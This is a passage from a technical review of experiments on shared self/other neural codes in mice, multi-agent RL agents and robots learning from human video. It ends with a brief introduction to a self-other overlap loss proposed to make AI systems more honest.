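In the mice, Zhang and colleagues recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the inner part of the frontal lobe. The shared dimensions accounted for about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other cells, and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons, which excite them. When a divider separated the mice, neither type had any significant shared dimensions.

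The two mice were mostly doing different things. The coordinated dimensions of their movement made up only 9% of the variance in behaviour, and in most pairs these dimensions did not involve the same movements in both mice. Attacks by one mouse often coincided with defence by the other, and pairs that fought more had more shared activity in their GABAergic neurons. *Ca2+ imaging of self and other in medial prefrontal cortex*, a study of mice competing in a tube, notes that the activity of two brains might correlate because the animals are pushing against each other. It distinguishes cells active only during an animal's own pushing from cells also active while the other animal resisted. Cells of the second kind could make two brains correlate strongly by linking two different actions.

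### The chaser and the explorer

The artificial agents moved up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid, and each could see a 7 × 7 area around itself. Each agent received 200 numbers as input. The first 100 marked its own tile, and the other 100 marked its partner's tile, or were all zero if the partner was out of view. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 rectified linear units. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs for 20,000 iterations of 4,000 steps each, or 80 million steps per pair, with a penalty on large weights.

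The chasers learned to head towards the explorers and collide with them. The explorers' rewards rose steeply at first, as they learned to find new tiles, then fell as the chasers improved. A classifier could use the activity of trained agents to detect collisions and whether the partner was approaching or escaping.

The main control was a non-social version of the game, with no reward for collisions and no view of the partner. Agents trained in it explored new tiles but did not seek each other out, and the same classifiers failed on them. To test whether common input could explain the shared dimensions, Zhang and colleagues gave non-social agents the same view of the partner as the social ones, or a view of the whole grid. These agents had almost no shared dimensions.

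This makes common input alone an unlikely explanation. But the non-social agents also rarely interacted, so their movements were less likely to make the networks covary. A stricter control would replay the observations from real chases to a non-social chaser and compare its activity with the original explorer's.

Zhang and colleagues also found shared dimensions in three other games: one that rewarded both agents for meeting, a coin-collecting game based on the prisoner's dilemma, and a visually richer game in which one agent tried to catch another that was gathering food. The agents in the last two games used other kinds of recurrent network, so the finding does not depend on one architecture.

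*Growth of the partner representation.* To measure how much of a chaser's activity reflected its partner, the researchers predicted the activity from both agents' positions and actions, then shifted the partner's behaviour in time and measured how much worse the prediction became. This measure excludes anything the chaser's own behaviour could explain. They applied it to the part of the activity that feeds into the chaser's choice of move.

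By this measure, partner representation grew during training in the social chasers and shrank in the non-social ones. Social chasers with stronger partner representation also made more collisions, and chasers represented their partners more strongly than explorers did. Zhang and colleagues take the correlation with collisions as evidence that agents that represent their partner better tend to perform better. However, a chaser that follows well keeps the explorer in view for longer, and so receives more information to represent. Replaying the same observations to chasers from different stages of training would show how much of the growth came from learning rather than from a better view.

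*Removing the shared dimensions.* For each pair, Zhang and colleagues found the top ten shared dimensions and removed them from the chaser's activity before the network calculated its next move. If the columns of $P$ are the ten directions, the activity $h$ becomes

$$h' = (I - PP^{\top})\,h$$

They then ran 100 new episodes with the altered chaser. It made significantly fewer collisions, kept the explorer in view less often and stayed farther from it on average. As a control, they removed 25 random components that did not overlap with the shared dimensions but explained about as much variance. This did not significantly reduce social behaviour.

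The control shows that removing that much activity does not always spoil the chase. But it does not match the two removals for how strongly the removed activity influenced the chaser's moves. The network has 256 dimensions, so if the 25 random directions had no particular relation to the output weights, they would contain about a tenth of those weights' squared length. The shared dimensions may contain far more, because activity that steers a chase will tend to covary with the agent being chased.

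All three measures of social behaviour would also get worse if the chaser simply moved badly. Counting the new tiles that the altered chaser visits would help check for this, because losing only partner information should leave exploration intact. A better control would remove directions that affect the choice of move as strongly as the shared ones but reflect only the chaser's own position.

The removal experiment, reported for the chasers, shows that activity aligned with the partner's network helps produce their chase. In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the researchers suggest that they have identified a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information, but their evidence covers only one brain region in mice and four simulated games.

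### Cooperation in mice and agents

Some of the same researchers later studied a task that two animals can complete only together (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*). Two mice, separated by a clear, perforated divider, earned water by poking their noses into separate ports at nearly the same time. The permitted gap between pokes shrank from 3 seconds to 0.75 during training. After training, 76% of pairs coordinated better than chance, and they did worse when an opaque divider blocked their view.

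The researchers recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, the region where Carrillo and colleagues had found cells that respond to pain. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own distance from its port and others tracked its partner's. With the opaque divider in place, the share tracking the partner fell by 76%, while the share tracking the mouse itself fell by 23%.

The artificial version used an 8 × 8 grid with a barrier down the middle. Each agent had a separate 256-unit recurrent network, and its input gave both agents' coordinates, the locations of both poke ports and the location of its own water port. The agents first learned to poke and drink independently. They then trained for another 4,000 iterations under a rule that rewarded pokes only within two steps of each other and penalised the rest:

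$$\text{reward} = 4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{steps}}$$

The ports moved to new places after each success, so the agents could not rely on a fixed rhythm. They learned to wait by standing idle or stepping back when the partner was farther from its port. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the input, cooperating agents made fewer correct pokes, but agents working independently were unaffected. This comparison, which the chaser experiment lacked, shows that losing the partner's position did not damage poking in general.

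Each network also estimated how much reward it could expect. In cooperating agents, this estimate rose both when the agent poked and when its partner did. This looks like matching, but the estimate reflected the chance of a reward, which both pokes improved. The partner's poke raised the estimate only when the agent was one or two steps from its own port and could still arrive in time.

The ablation experiment targeted two groups of units. "Hold" units were active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far from the other port. "Proceed" units were active when both agents were near their ports. Jiang and colleagues ranked the units in each group by how well they fitted the group's description and zeroed as many as 40 of them.

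| Units removed | Total pokes | Correct trials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fell by 73% | Fell | Did not rise |
| Hold | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing random units had little effect, even in numbers large enough to match the variance of the task-related units. Agents without hold units poked about as often but at the wrong times, while those without proceed units mostly stopped poking. These two distinct deficits are better evidence than a single drop in performance, because general damage would be unlikely to produce both.

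The proceed units' activity correlates with both the agent's approach and its partner's, but this doesn't show that they are mirror units, because the agents had learned to approach together. If a unit tracks only the agent's own distance, with a correlation of 0.9, and the two agents' distances correlate at 0.8, the unit will correlate with the partner's distance at 0.72 without carrying any separate information about the partner. Removing such a unit would also reduce poking sharply, as removing the proceed units did. To find out which units respond to both agents, a researcher could hold the agent still and move only its partner.

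The hold units respond in opposite directions to the two agents' nearness, which resembles counter-matching. However, both groups track positions. This task can't be used to test for an action code because an agent pokes simply by entering the port's tile, and there is no competing action to compare with poking.

The dissertation *Learning to work with others*, which describes the same task, reports that the brain processes information about the self and about the partner separately. It also describes a network based on this separation, with two attention heads (components that select which parts of the input to use). One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the rest of the environment. Agents with this design handled new partners and settings better than agents with a single head, so good cooperation evidently does not require one code for self and other.

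### What removal proves

If removing some activity changes behaviour, and removing comparable activity does not, the network was using the first activity for that behaviour. The result doesn't show what the activity represents, or whether the agent uses the same code for its own actions. In the two-unit example, fixing unit 2 at its average value of 2 makes B's actions unreadable and leaves A's just as readable. An agent that had to respond to B would then fail, even though its codes were at right angles. Similarly, a chaser that loses information about the explorer will chase badly whether or not it has a matching code.

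The experiments on animals have the same limitation on a larger scale, because they affected matching and unmatched cells alike. Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the anterior cingulate cortex of six rats. These rats froze less than eight control rats when they saw another rat receive shocks, but froze just as much at the frightening tone. Jiang and colleagues used light to silence the region in mice for one second, which reduced success when they did it before a poke but not after one. Both results show that the region contributes to a particular response at a particular time, but both teams say that the role of the specific cells or codes remains to be tested.

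A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in more than one place. Removing a direction that only partly overlaps with another may also have too small an effect to notice. If the codes for doing and seeing are at an angle $\theta$, removing the seeing direction leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the difference between the agent's own actions. At 30° half of the difference remains, and at 60° about 87% does, which may be enough for the agent to choose correctly. Cross-decoding can therefore detect a partial match even when removing the seeing direction has no visible effect on behaviour.

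Setting units to zero can damage performance for reasons unrelated to what the units represent, because it may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing a unit's activity with its average, or with its value from another moment in the game, reduces this risk.

Removal also does not distinguish matching from counter-matching. Reversing the sign of a direction in $P$ leaves the matrix $I - PP^{\top}$ unchanged, so it deletes the code for "lifting rather than chopping" and the code for "chopping rather than lifting" in the same way. To find the sign, the researcher has to add activity as well as remove it. Borenstein did this with the evolved imitators and found that activating a mirror unit made the agent perform the corresponding action.

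### An experiment that would settle it

In the published experiments, researchers both found and removed the code while the agents were interacting. To test for matching, researchers should find the code in one condition, either interacting or working alone, and remove it in the other. If removing the code for B's actions impairs A when A is working alone, the impairment cannot come from losing information about a partner, because there is no partner.

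The chasers are poorly suited to this test. They could not stay still, so they always moved while they watched, and a chaser that sees the explorer go left will often go left itself. The code for the observed move would then include the chaser's own response. The nose-poke agents could stay idle, but they had only one action of interest. The kitchen avoids both problems if A can wait and has four actions.

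On half of the training trials, A works alone and carries out the action on an order card. On the others, A sees B lift, chop, wash or serve, and has to stay still until one of four coloured lights comes on. The first colour means that A should copy B. Each of the other three matches B's actions to A's responses in a different way, so that across the four colours each of B's actions leads equally often to each of A's four responses. Before the light comes on, A has seen B's action but has no information about which response will be correct, so activity that distinguishes B's actions during the wait cannot be a prepared response.

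After training, the researcher freezes the weights and cross-decodes between A's own actions and the waiting period. The next step is to find the directions that distinguish B's four actions during the wait, and to remove them or add to them in other conditions:

| Change to A's activity | Separate codes | Matching | Counter-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the code for B's actions while A waits | A responds wrongly to B | A responds wrongly to B | A responds wrongly to B |
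| Remove the same code while A works alone | No effect | A confuses its own actions | A confuses its own actions |
| Add the difference "B lifts" minus "B chops" while A works alone | Little effect on A's choice | A lifts more often | A chops more often |

The first row is close to what the published removals tested, but its outcome is the same in every column, so only the second and third rows can distinguish the explanations. The comparison should also include removing other directions that carry as much variance and affect A's outputs as strongly. Otherwise, a failure in the second row could just mean that the removed directions were important for movement.

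The reverse test removes the code for A's own actions only during the wait. The researcher changes the recurrent activity, so that the effect carries forward, and stops when the light comes on, so that A can still act normally. If A then responds wrongly under all four colours, it was using its own-action code to remember what B did. If A responds correctly, it was storing B's action somewhere else.

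Copying would give the networks an incentive to match, but balancing the colours removes it, so a negative result would apply only to networks trained this way. The researcher could train a second set of networks with the copying light appearing on seven trials out of ten. This would restore much of the incentive but would also allow A to start preparing to copy during the wait. If only the second set showed a match, the researcher would need to test whether the match was more than that preparation.

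## Testing for matching between human demonstrators and robots

A robot that learns from people must learn from partners whose bodies differ from its own. A human hand has five fingers and may reach for an egg along a path that a gripper on a jointed arm cannot follow. For a robot to match a human grasp, its network must represent fingers closing on an egg the same way it represents its own gripper closing on one, even though the two look and move differently.

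Engineers have a practical interest in this matching because people can record themselves doing chores more easily than they can steer a robot through them. Researchers call it "transfer" when human recordings improve a robot's performance. A matching code could produce transfer, but so could simpler kinds of learning, such as finding out which objects matter in a new kitchen.

### A robot that first watched itself

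In *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks* (2021), Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues trained a network on a simulated robot arm that pushed or grasped an object from various directions. They filmed 100 of these actions from the robot's viewpoint and used 80 for training. They paired the images with seven numbers, six for the arm's joint angles and one for how far the hand was open.

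One part of the network encodes images and another encodes joint values, each as a vector of 128 numbers. During training, the network blends the two vectors:

$$R = p\,R_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{joint}}$$

The weight $p$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each training step. The network has to use the blend $R$ to predict both the image and the joint values at another moment in the action. When $p$ is close to 1, it must work out the joint values almost entirely from the image, and when $p$ is close to 0, it must work out the image almost entirely from the joint values. This encourages the network to give an image and the joint values from the same moment nearly the same vector. Heyes's account of mirror neurons relies on similar experience, in which an animal sees its own hand while moving it.

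Seker and colleagues then placed a second robot at another side of the table and gave the network a snapshot of it, without joint values. The network had never been given an image of another robot before. In one trial, the second robot sat opposite the first and pulled the object towards itself. The first robot could copy the movement by pulling the object towards its own body, or copy the effect by pushing the object away, which would send it in the same direction across the table. The network generated joint values for a pull. When the researchers hid everything except the second robot's hand, the network generated a push, and when they also showed the robot's base, it generated a pull again. The network could therefore match either the movement or its effect, depending on how much of the second robot was visible.

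These trials resemble cross-decoding, because the part of the network that produces joint values had learned only from the robot's own actions. Simple image matching does not explain the result. Two of the snapshots produced the same movement as the other robot's. For both, the training image with the most similar pixels came from a different action, while the training image with the most similar code came from the matching action.

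Seker and colleagues also trained ten networks on images and joint values and ten on images alone. The first ten produced the matching movement every time for both snapshots. The image-only networks did so six times out of ten for one snapshot and four out of ten for the other, and otherwise produced garbled images. Joint values helped, but the researchers had chosen the two snapshots because the full model already gave a matching response to them. The perfect score probably overstates how often the full model would produce matching movements in new scenes. The demonstrator was another robot arm, so the network did not have to match a human hand.

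### Human video as one more body

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues studied this harder case with a much larger network in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which they presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model takes camera images and a written command and produces a robot's movements. π0.5 builds on a network already trained on images and text, and learns from recordings of people operating robots. It can first predict the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then the path that each gripper should take.

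The human data totaled 14 hours. People did the tasks while wearing a head camera and smaller wrist cameras, which were similar to those on the robot's arms. Software tracked 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define the hand's position and orientation, and described its movement in the same way as a gripper's. They used the head camera's movement as a substitute for the movement of the robot's base.

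Kareer and colleagues then trained the model on human and robot recordings with the same objectives, as if the human were another robot. They call this transfer without explicit alignment because no training objective rewarded similar codes for the two bodies. However, they manually aligned the action formats, except for opening and closing the hand. They found this too hard to estimate from video, so the model learned to control the gripper from robot data alone.

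For each task, they further trained (fine-tuned) π0.5 on equal amounts of human data from a new situation and robot data from the most similar familiar situation. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned on only the robot data.

| Task | What only the human data showed | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
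| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing (clearing a table) | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures are the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. The bussing figure is a score for correctly placed objects, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy. Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials, so the standard error of the spice and dresser gains is about 15 percentage points with 20 trials per model and about 10 percentage points with 40. The spice gain is much larger than that, but the dresser gain is less certain.

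The egg result is the clearest sign that the robot learned something specific from people. Without the human data, it put eggs into the cartons at random. The model did not predict subtasks in words during the egg and bussing tests, so the improvement had to come through its movement predictions. But these include where to move, so the robot could have learned from people that brown eggs belong in the right-hand carton without having a common code for a human reach and its own.

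On the spice and dresser tasks, human data helped most when the researchers used it for both subtasks and movements. When they used it for subtasks only, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already on the tray.

Kareer and colleagues also replaced the human data for bussing with 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm. The human data and the other arm's data each improved performance, but neither helped as much as data from the robot under test. This supports their description of the human as another body in the training data, but it provides little evidence about how the network encodes that body.

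### Pretraining and the benefit of human data

To find out when human data helps, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points that differed in pretraining (the training before fine-tuning). The first, 0%, had no robot training. The next four used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, recorded on the same types of robot as in the tests. The sixth also included data from many other robots. From each starting point, they fine-tuned one model with human data and one without.

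Adding human data did not help at 0% or 25% pretraining diversity, but it clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and it helped even more after pretraining with other robots. On the dresser task, human data did not help at any level up to 50% and may have hurt performance. On the egg task, as pretraining became more diverse, the model without human data soon stopped improving, while the model with human data kept improving. The robot recordings never showed sorting, so they must have helped the model use the human recordings.

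Kareer and colleagues call this emergence, meaning that the ability appears only once pretraining is large and varied enough. The experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity, and Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) attributes the change to both. Researchers could separate them by varying the number of scenes and tasks while keeping the number of hours fixed.

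Better pretraining may also increase the benefit of human data without changing the model's code for human actions. A robot that often drops eggs will score badly even if human data has taught it which carton each egg belongs in, so improving its grip alone could increase the benefit of that data. Recording which carton the robot heads for, whether or not the egg arrives, would help separate knowledge of the task from skill at carrying it out.

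*HOST* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a robot that learns new tasks from a single human video. Its success rose steadily as the researchers added training on pairs of robot recordings and kept the paired human and robot data the same. Robot experience therefore seems to help robots use human demonstrations in more than one system.

### Why overlapping plots do not establish matching

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining leads the model to represent humans and robots in the same way. Their evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show long vectors as points on a page so that similar vectors tend to be close together. They gave the fine-tuned models human and robot observations and took the first 200 output vectors from the final layer of the part that handles images and language. They averaged these vectors, which they say correspond roughly to the "task", and plotted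 each average as a point.

Without pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. Physical Intelligence points out that all the models were trained on the same human data, and only during fine-tuning, so the differences between the plots must come from the robot data. This is a reasonable explanation of the overlap, but the overlap doesn't show that actions match.

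Consider two invented networks that each encode an action as two numbers:

| Network | Human grasps | Human releases | Robot grasps | Robot releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups overlap | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Groups lie apart | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In the first network, the human and robot points coincide exactly, but a human grasp has the same code as a robot release, which is counter-matching. In the second network, the human and robot points are far apart, but a probe that checks whether the first number is positive works for both bodies.

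Replacing the plot with a distance between the groups would not fix this. The Wasserstein distance, a common choice, is roughly the least average movement needed to turn one group of points into the other. It is 0 for the first network and 10 for the second, so the wrong network scores as better matched. *H2RBench* (2026) used a version of this distance, along with t-SNE plots, to study a model trained on human and robot motion. The groups overlapped only partly, and greater overlap was associated with better transfer. The overlap may therefore help predict performance without showing which actions share a code.

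Plots can also hide differences between groups. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robots on a mixture of simulated and real data. The two kinds of data seemed to overlap in their plots, but a small classifier could tell them apart with almost 100% accuracy.

Lei and colleagues argue that a robot's codes for simulation and the real world should be similar but not identical. If the codes are far apart, the robot learns nothing from the simulation, and if they are identical, it may use a simulated movement that fails in the real world. In most of their settings, success was higher when the codes were closer, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. When they trained a network to keep the codes apart, average success fell from 52% to 47%. But when the simulated and target environments looked alike but had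 different physics, the correlation could become negative. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that learns from people, because it has to distinguish its own body from the demonstrator's. A classifier's ability to tell human from robot is therefore not evidence against matching.

Even if the human and robot points in Kareer and colleagues' plots really do overlap, the overlap could have several causes. The egg recordings show eggs and cartons whether a human or a robot is packing, and an average over 200 vectors may mostly reflect shared content like this. The written command may also be the same for both. By the argument from small weights, the shared action format gives the network a reason to develop a matching code, but then the researchers supplied much of the correspondence through that format.

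The choice of layer also matters. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) replaced activity at different layers of π0.5 and two other models and checked how the predicted movements changed. The part that produces movements relied on a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. Similarity in the final layer may therefore have little to do with how the robot moves.

### Replications and conflicting results in 2026

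Other groups have confirmed that human data can help. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, fine-tuned π0.5 on five hours of robot data, either alone or with five hours of human data. In unfamiliar scenes, the human data raised success from 20% to 40% at putting objects in a container, and from 30% to 45% at placing a cup on a saucer. In familiar scenes, it lowered success by ten percentage points on each task. They did not examine the model's internal activity.

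In the closest replication of the scaling result, *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a different model on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without a similar amount of human data. Adding human data reduced performance at the smaller sizes and began to help at 1,000 hours. This agrees with Kareer and colleagues' finding that scale matters, but the amounts of human and robot data increased together, so the improvement might have come from either.

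The same work suggests that scale alone may not make the human and robot codes more similar. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to describe each movement in a sentence, using the same templates for hands and grippers. In a t-SNE plot, human and robot points overlapped more with this objective than without it, when they mostly occupied separate regions. The shared descriptions may have helped the model to recognise the same movement in both bodies, or the points may simply represent the sentences it was about to produce.

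*EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a network learned only to predict movements, its human and robot points stayed separate, and adding human data made the robot worse at two of three tasks. People tended to hold a cup from the side, while the gripper had to grasp it from the front, and the robot copied movements it could not carry out. When demonstrators copied the robot's grasp and viewpoint, their data helped.

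Li and colleagues then trained the network to also predict how the scene would change. The human and robot points moved closer together, and performance improved when the network predicted the motion of objects or general visual features instead of exact pixels. A plausible reason is that a cup ends up on a saucer in much the same way whoever puts it there. The overlap could come from a shared code for the action's effect, like a unit in the kitchen example that responds when the pot leaves the counter.

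These results need not contradict those of Kareer and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, without broad robot pretraining, so their movement-only network may resemble π0.5 at the low end of the scale. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports another condition from tests across several laboratories and robots, where more human data helped only if some of the human and robot recordings shared a task and scene.

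Transfer from humans to robots may work better when the two share less of the network. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) reports that human videos raised success on some simple tasks from 29.2% to 82.8%, but results on the most complex task were inconclusive. Specialising parts of the network for each body significantly increased the benefit.

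### Measures that compare actions

Retrieval tests come closer to measuring matching because they check which actions go together. The researcher takes the code for a human clip, finds the robot clip with the most similar code, and checks whether the two clips show the same thing. In *SALA* (2026), a network trained only to reconstruct video found a robot clip of the same task 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for random choice. Adding an alignment objective raised this to 34.2%. But matching the clips by their written descriptions achieved 55%, so a network could do well on this test by encoding the kind of information in a caption.

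*GALA* (2026) tested matching on actions, which are narrower than tasks, using clips of a human hand, a gripper and two robot hands grasping, holding and releasing. METIS, an existing model, retrieved the right action 33.3% of the time, which is chance level for three actions.

*Nexus-VLA* (2026) tested a model designed to give humans and robots a shared code. The human and robot clips came from different tasks, each with four stages: approach, grasp, transport and place. The model found the right stage 47% of the time starting from a human clip and 76% starting from a robot clip, compared with 25% by chance. A shared task cannot explain this result, but the model could do fairly well by detecting whether the hand was holding something. The test would be more convincing with several different actions on an object already in the hand.

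Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of cross-decoding in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*. They trained a network to predict, from one person's demonstration, what another person would do in a different scene. They then recorded the network's activity for clips of three kinds of robot, none of which had appeared in training. A regression fitted to this activity for two of the robots predicted features of the third robot's future motion, such as its distance and speed.

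The average correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.24, compared with 0.01 for the video model before this training. The same test across three collections of human video gave 0.18, compared with 0.06. These correlations are low, and the trained network also received the future actions from a similar demonstration, which may have raised them. Park and colleagues tested transfer only from human to human and robot to robot, so the results do not show whether the network uses the same code for humans and robots.

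### Separating actions from scenes

A better test would use a person and a robot that each open and close the same drawer. The scene and the object would then be the same for both actions. The researcher would cross-decode opening and closing between the robot clips and the human clips. Drawers in new rooms would show whether the code depends on one scene. Several controls would help to identify what the probe detects:

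| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the model the same neutral command with every clip | Whether the probe depends on wording |
| Start with the drawer half open in every clip | Whether the drawer's starting position gives away the action |
| Hide the hand and the gripper | Whether the moving drawer is enough |
| Show a drawer that moves by itself | Whether the code represents the effect instead of the action |
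| Test the model before it trains on human data | Whether robot pretraining alone produces a match |
| Fine-tune another model with the human's forward and backward movements swapped in the labels | Whether the match follows the action format, in which case this model should counter-match |

The researcher should use short sequences of images, since one frame of a half-open drawer may not show which way it is moving. The researcher should also test the probe at the layers that affect the robot's movements. If the network uses a matching code to choose its actions, adding the human "opens" minus "closes" difference to the robot's activity at those layers should make the robot more likely to open the drawer.

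Grasping would be a particularly useful second test with π0.5. Kareer and colleagues gave the model no labels for when the human hand opened or closed, so a probe trained on the robot's gripper and tested on human hands could not succeed just because the two shared labels. The subtask descriptions could still link human and robot grasps through phrases such as "pick up", so the researcher should repeat the fine-tuning without those descriptions.

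Both tests would show whether a model uses the same code for human and robot actions, but the human clips come from a camera on the demonstrator's head. During training, the model predicts the movement of the demonstrator's hands as if it were controlling them. In the macaque experiments, by contrast, a monkey sat still and watched somebody else act. To test the same situation in a robot, a researcher could train a probe on the robot's own actions, then apply it while the robot waits and a person across the table opens or closes the drawer. If the probe works on human clips from a head camera but fails when the robot watches from across the table, the shared code depends on seeing the action from the actor's viewpoint.

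## Training for matching on purpose

Kareer and colleagues gave π0.5 no objective that rewarded similar codes for people and robots, so any overlap had to emerge from the data. Other researchers build matching in through the network's design or an extra term in its training loss. Only emergent matching is evidence about the conditions that produce matching, but building it in allows researchers to compare networks that differ only in whether they match, and so to learn what matching does.

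### Using an agent's own policy to model others

The agents of Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out which goal would have made them act as the other player did. An agent's network takes the state of the game $s$, the agent's own goal $z_{self}$ and an estimate of the other player's goal $\tilde z_{other}$, and outputs a probability for each action. The agent uses the same network, with the same weights $\theta$, in two ways:

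$$\text{acting: } f(s_{self}, z_{self}, \tilde z_{other}; \theta) \qquad \text{inferring: } f(s_{other}, \tilde z_{other}, z_{self}; \theta)$$

To infer the other player's goal, the agent swaps the two goals and takes the other player's position. It compares the action it predicts with the one the other player took, then adjusts $\tilde z_{other}$, but not the weights, to make the action taken more likely. In the kitchen, if A would go to the sink only when its goal was clean plates, seeing B go there would shift A's estimate of B's goal towards clean plates.

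In one game, two agents earned a shared reward for collecting coins in either agent's assigned colour and lost reward for coins in a third colour. Neither knew the other's colour. The self-modelling agents collected more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents that used a separate network to predict their partner's actions did not, although their predictions were correct about half the time.

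The same method worked in a competitive game, where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients. Self-modelling agents won 75–80% of games against agents without the method, which won 15–20%. The advantage was smaller in a third game, where one agent had to hold a door open for the other, because an agent could use its own policy to predict its partner only after learning both roles.

These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of reusing the policy. The self-modelling agents also received an explicit guess at the other player's goal, which the agents with a separate predictor did not. Testing a separate network that also inferred goals would show which difference mattered.

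The design guarantees some matching near the output, because A uses the same output weights to step left and to predict that B will step left. However, A makes the prediction in a separate run of the network, and only the goal estimate carries over to the run that chooses A's action. A researcher would need to cross-decode between the two runs to find out how much of the hidden activity matches.

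An agent's own policy is also a poor guide to a partner that behaves very differently. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the two behave alike. It starts from a trained agent's weights and fits them to another agent's behaviour, with a penalty for changing them. In a small grid world, a system that started from a food-collecting agent learned to imitate one that headed for the lower-left edge, despite a decoy that moved at random. Starting the same system from random weights would show how much the first agent's experience helped.

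The alternative is a dedicated observer, such as the one in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which consists of three networks. The first summarises an agent's past episodes, the second summarises the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. In the simplest experiment, the observer trained on 1,000 agents that moved at random but favoured different directions. It learned to predict an agent's next move from a few past moves almost as well as the best possible statistical estimate. In other experiments, it learned that agents can act on false beliefs about where objects are.

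This observer never acts in the grid world, so it has no representation of its own actions for its representation of others' actions to match. As Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, it also has the practical advantage of not needing to be able to perform the behaviour it predicts.

### A loss that aligns seeing and doing

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, trained two networks together. One recognised actions in videos, and the other controlled a simulated robot arm. Two linear maps turned the video network's code $u$ and the control network's code $e$ into vectors of 1,024 numbers, $z_u$ and $z_e$. For a batch of $B$ matched pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $z_u$ for video $i$ and $z_e$ for performance $j$. The alignment loss is

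$$L_{align} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when each video is more similar to its own performance than to the others in the batch, and the second is small when each performance is more similar to its own video than to the others. The constant $\tau$, usually 0.1, sets how sharply the loss penalises wrong matches. With two pairs and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.00005 if matched codes have a similarity of 1 and mismatched codes 0, but about 0.69 if all four similarities are equal. The networks therefore can't reduce the loss by giving every action the same code.

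A video and a performance counted as a pair if they had the same written instruction, such as opening the top drawer, even if they came from different episodes. Across 18 tasks, adding the loss raised recognition accuracy from 71.6% to 74.9% and the robot's success rate from 85.3% to 88.8%. Success at sorting shapes rose from 49.3% to 66.7%, but success at sliding a block fell from 86.7% to 82.7%.

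Most of the benefit disappeared when a pair had to share only a broad type of action, such as opening any drawer. With $\tau$ still at 0.1, recognition was no better than without the loss, and the robot's success rate was only 85.7%. The networks seem to have gained more from sharing details, such as which drawer to open, than from sharing a general code for opening. Training with deliberately mismatched pairs would show whether any of the gain came just from having an extra loss.

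Zhu and colleagues also looked for alignment between networks trained separately, without the loss. They froze both networks and trained only the two linear maps. The nearest match to a new example came from the same action more than 60% of the time. Alignment rose quickly early in training and was higher on examples where the networks succeeded. Zhu and colleagues suggest that both networks had come to represent the same underlying reality.

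A simpler explanation is that both codes reflect the written instruction. The control network receives the instruction as input, and the video network learned from videos paired with text. Using a separate map for each network also makes the test weaker than cross-decoding. If performing a lift raises a unit's activity and seeing one lowers it, one of the maps can reverse the sign, and the codes will appear to match perfectly. The 60% figure shows that the two networks contain similar information, but not that they use the same code. Even with the alignment loss, the system is two linked networks, and nobody tested whether the control network used its own action codes when it watched another robot.

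### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used a matching loss to try to make AI systems more honest. They drew on research that links empathy to similar brain activity for one's own experiences and other people's. They run a model once on an input about itself and once on a similar input about someone else, then train it to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of activity:

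$$L_{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert A_{self} - A_{other}\rVert^2$$

Here $A_{self}$ and $A_{other}$ each contain $n$ numbers from the chosen part of the network.

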